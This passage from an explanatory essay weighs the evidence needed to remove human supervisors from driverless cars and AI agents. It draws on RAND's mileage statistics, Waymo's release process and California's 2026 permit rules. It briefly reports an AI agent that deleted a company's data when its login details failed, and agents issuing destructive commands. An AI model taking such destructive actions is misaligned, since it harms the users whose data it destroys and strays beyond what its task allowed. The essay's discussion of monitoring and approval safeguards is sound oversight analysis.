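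AI agents have the same problem. When a user rejects an agent's command that would have deleted customer records, no harm appears in the log, but the developer should still count the command as a failure of the agent. The developer can check what the command would have done by running it on a copy of the database, which is much easier than simulating traffic.

### How much clean experience is enough

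Suppose a system fails in a share p of its trials, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a clean run of n trials is good evidence that the true failure rate is lower than p. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

After n trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The true rate may be far lower, but these trials alone don't show that.

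*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this formula to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The table shows this result and the report's figures for harder questions and more common events, all at 95% confidence.

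| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

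A single death would raise the required mileage from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone. Waymo's experience supports their conclusion, since its driverless mileage reached about 270 million only in June 2026, more than five years after it opened driverless rides to the public.

Evidence about agents can build up much faster. To show that an agent takes a destructive action in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks, a company needs about 30,000 tasks without one, which takes a month if its staff give the agent 1,000 tasks a day. But at that volume, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean a destructive action every ten days. Ruling out a rate above one a year would take three years without a destructive action.

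The calculation also assumes that reviewers find every destructive action. If they find only half, the company needs 60,000 apparently clean tasks instead of 30,000. The tasks must also resemble the agent's future work. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data was doing a routine job until its login details failed. Thousands of jobs with working logins would have revealed little about what it would do when they failed.

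### New versions, new settings and indirect evidence

Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that RAND's inference assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Developers of cars and agents constantly break this assumption. Suppose a company replaces its agent's model every two weeks. At 1,000 tasks a day, no version completes more than 14,000 tasks, so even a perfect record cannot bring the upper bound on the failure rate below about one in 4,700.

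The company can carry over earlier evidence if it has good reason to think the update did not introduce new destructive errors. That is an engineering judgment that can't be derived from 3/n. The company can also rerun old incidents on the new software, but the results will probably look too good. Schwall and colleagues decided against using Waymo's latest software in their simulations because engineers had already used lessons from the 2019 takeovers to improve it.

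Evidence gathered in one setting is weaker in a new one, even if the software stays the same. Waymo's excellent overall record did not predict its trouble in freeway construction zones. An agent enters a new setting when it moves from a test database to the live one or gains access to email.

Counting less severe events can provide evidence sooner. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so estimating a fleet's injury rate takes about a seventieth of the mileage. This helps only if a car that causes fewer injuries also causes fewer deaths. A car could be very good at avoiding minor collisions in city traffic and still fail to recognize a worker in a closed freeway lane.

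According to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), Waymo assesses severe crashes separately. It lists foreseeable situations with a high potential for injury, tests the software in them, and tracks how often it still discovers new ones. In other simulated conflicts, it compares the car with a model of a driver who is sober and already looking at the danger. That driver is a stricter standard than the average human driver, and closer to what a good supervisor could do.

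### How Waymo decides

Waymo (2025) says that the industry has no consensus on how a company should show that its cars are ready. Waymo has removed the driver in stages. In early 2020, it was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week around Phoenix, and only 5% to 10% of them had nobody at the wheel. The driverless cars kept to roads with speed limits of 45 mph or less and did not drive in heavy rain or dust storms.

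The company now judges each software release against twelve written criteria, which include cybersecurity, predicted collisions and how often cars get stuck. It sets the targets before each evaluation, so managers can't easily lower them after seeing disappointing results. A committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, then a Safety Board decides and sets the conditions of release, such as the weather the cars may drive in and the maximum mileage in each city. After the release, staff monitor the fleet and can suspend all or part of the service.

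Waymo's process is a much better basis for removing a driver than a predicted date, but outsiders can't check it. Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets, and the board weighs the criteria together without requiring a pass on each. So nobody outside the company can tell what result would have kept a driver in the car. The people who challenge the process are independent of those who run it, but they also work for Waymo.

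### California's permits

A regulator can provide an outside check. Under rules California adopted in April 2026, a company goes through three stages. The table shows these stages for an ordinary car that doesn't need a driver.

| Stage | At the wheel | Main evidence the company needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Trained test driver | Driver's record and training |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | 50,000 autonomous miles with a test driver, and a safety case |
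| Public service | Nobody | 50,000 more miles without a driver, and a safety case |

In the first stage, the California DMV regulations protect the quality of supervision. Test drivers must be able to take over immediately, and the company must train them to recover from hazardous situations. The training must also match each driver's experience to the maturity of the system. A company that expects to need test drivers for only a few months must still meet these requirements.

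To move on, the company has to describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the safety case to cover malfunctions, hazards that arise without any malfunction, the AI itself, cybersecurity and operations. The company also submits a year of data on collisions, hard braking and immobilized cars. The department may consult outside experts. It asks only for a description of how the evidence supports the argument, because it thought the full evidence could be too technical and voluminous. It can request more, but its review starts from the company's account.

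The mileage requirement is weak evidence of safety by itself. Even if a car completes 50,000 miles without a crash, the 3/n rule excludes only crash rates above one per 16,700 miles. Human drivers have about one reported crash per 526,000 miles, so a car with a crash rate 30 times as high could plausibly pass. Those miles can still reveal frequent problems, but most of the evidence of safety has to come from the safety case. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says California will be the only state to require a set number of miles. A bill before Congress in May 2026 would have stopped states from restricting cars whose manufacturer has a safety case.

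California also makes it possible to return to human supervision. A company that tests without drivers must keep a valid permit for testing with them. Before it extends driverless testing to new conditions, it must complete another 25,000 miles in those conditions with a safety driver. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says the department can restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or weather conditions without banning it entirely.

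These rules would also apply if Tesla tried to make its customers' cars driverless through a software update. Tesla would need a deployment permit in California, and the miles its customers have supervised would not count toward it, because the required miles must be driven under a testing permit.

A company could remove an agent's approval prompts in stages. It might first let the agent read records without approval, then edit copies, then edit live records that can be restored, and finally delete records. Before each stage, the company would write down how many error-free tasks it requires and what kind of error would bring the prompts back. Anthropic's auto mode already has a simple version of this last rule, since approval prompts return after the agent's actions are repeatedly blocked.

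### When the supervisor adds risk

A developer can also keep a supervisor for too long. Musk makes this point by comparing drivers to elevator operators, who would now only add danger. He is right that anyone who can correct a machine can also make it do something dangerous. But an elevator moves along a single line in a closed shaft and can nearly always stop safely. A car on a highway has far more ways to fail, so it may need a supervisor for much longer.

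The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows how a human supervisor can make an accident worse. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how operators thought too much water was flowing and shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. More than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. But the control room did not show the operators the plant's condition properly, and they had to infer one crucial water level from a different tank. Better instruments might have prevented the mistake without removing the operators.

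Whether a supervisor reduces harm depends on how good the machine is. Suppose a car would crash ten times per million miles on its own. Its driver prevents six of those crashes and causes one by intervening wrongly, so there are five crashes in total. After several updates, the car would crash once per million miles on its own. The driver, who now pays less attention, prevents 0.3 crashes and causes 0.5, so there are 1.2 crashes with the driver and the car is safer without one.

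In 2019, Musk told Fridman about two conditions for removing human supervision from a car. One, that having someone watch the car makes no real difference, is nearly the right test. He suggested judging by crashes because deaths are too rare. The other, that the car be far safer than a person, is a different test, because a car could be three times safer than the average driver and still have crashes that an attentive supervisor would prevent.

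### When the supervisor only takes the blame

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the nearest human operator when that person is blamed for an accident they had little control over. The operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, for example, a newspaper headline attributed it mainly to human error, although managers had ignored recurring problems with the plant's filters.

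Elish also applies the idea to the Uber operator in Tempe, who was facing possible criminal charges. The idea only partly fits her case, because she could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road. But blaming only her would hide Uber's decisions about staffing and braking.

Companies have an incentive to keep a supervisor who no longer helps, because they can point to that person's approval after something goes wrong. An office worker who approves 300 commands a day can't examine each one. Before a company treats that worker as a safeguard, it should show that they have the time, information and authority to stop a harmful command.

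### Data that would settle the question

The most direct evidence would come from randomly assigning similar tasks to an agent with and without a human approver, then comparing all the harm in each group, including any that the approvers caused. A company could do this safely on copies of its databases. For cars, the same experiment would be slow and possibly dangerous. Detecting a 20% improvement on a known crash rate takes 65 million miles, and comparing two fleets would take even more.

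Car developers can replay each human intervention in simulation and record whether it prevented harm, caused harm or made no difference. They also need to know how many errors the supervisor misses, which they can measure by planting errors, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. With cars, they would have to do this in a simulator or on a test track.

If supervisors catch most of the errors planted to test them but almost never find a real one, the system probably makes very few errors, and the developer has good grounds to remove the supervisors. If they miss most of the planted errors, they aren't much help, but the developer can't judge the system by how rarely they intervene. In that case, the developer should restrict the system or find a better safeguard before letting it run alone.
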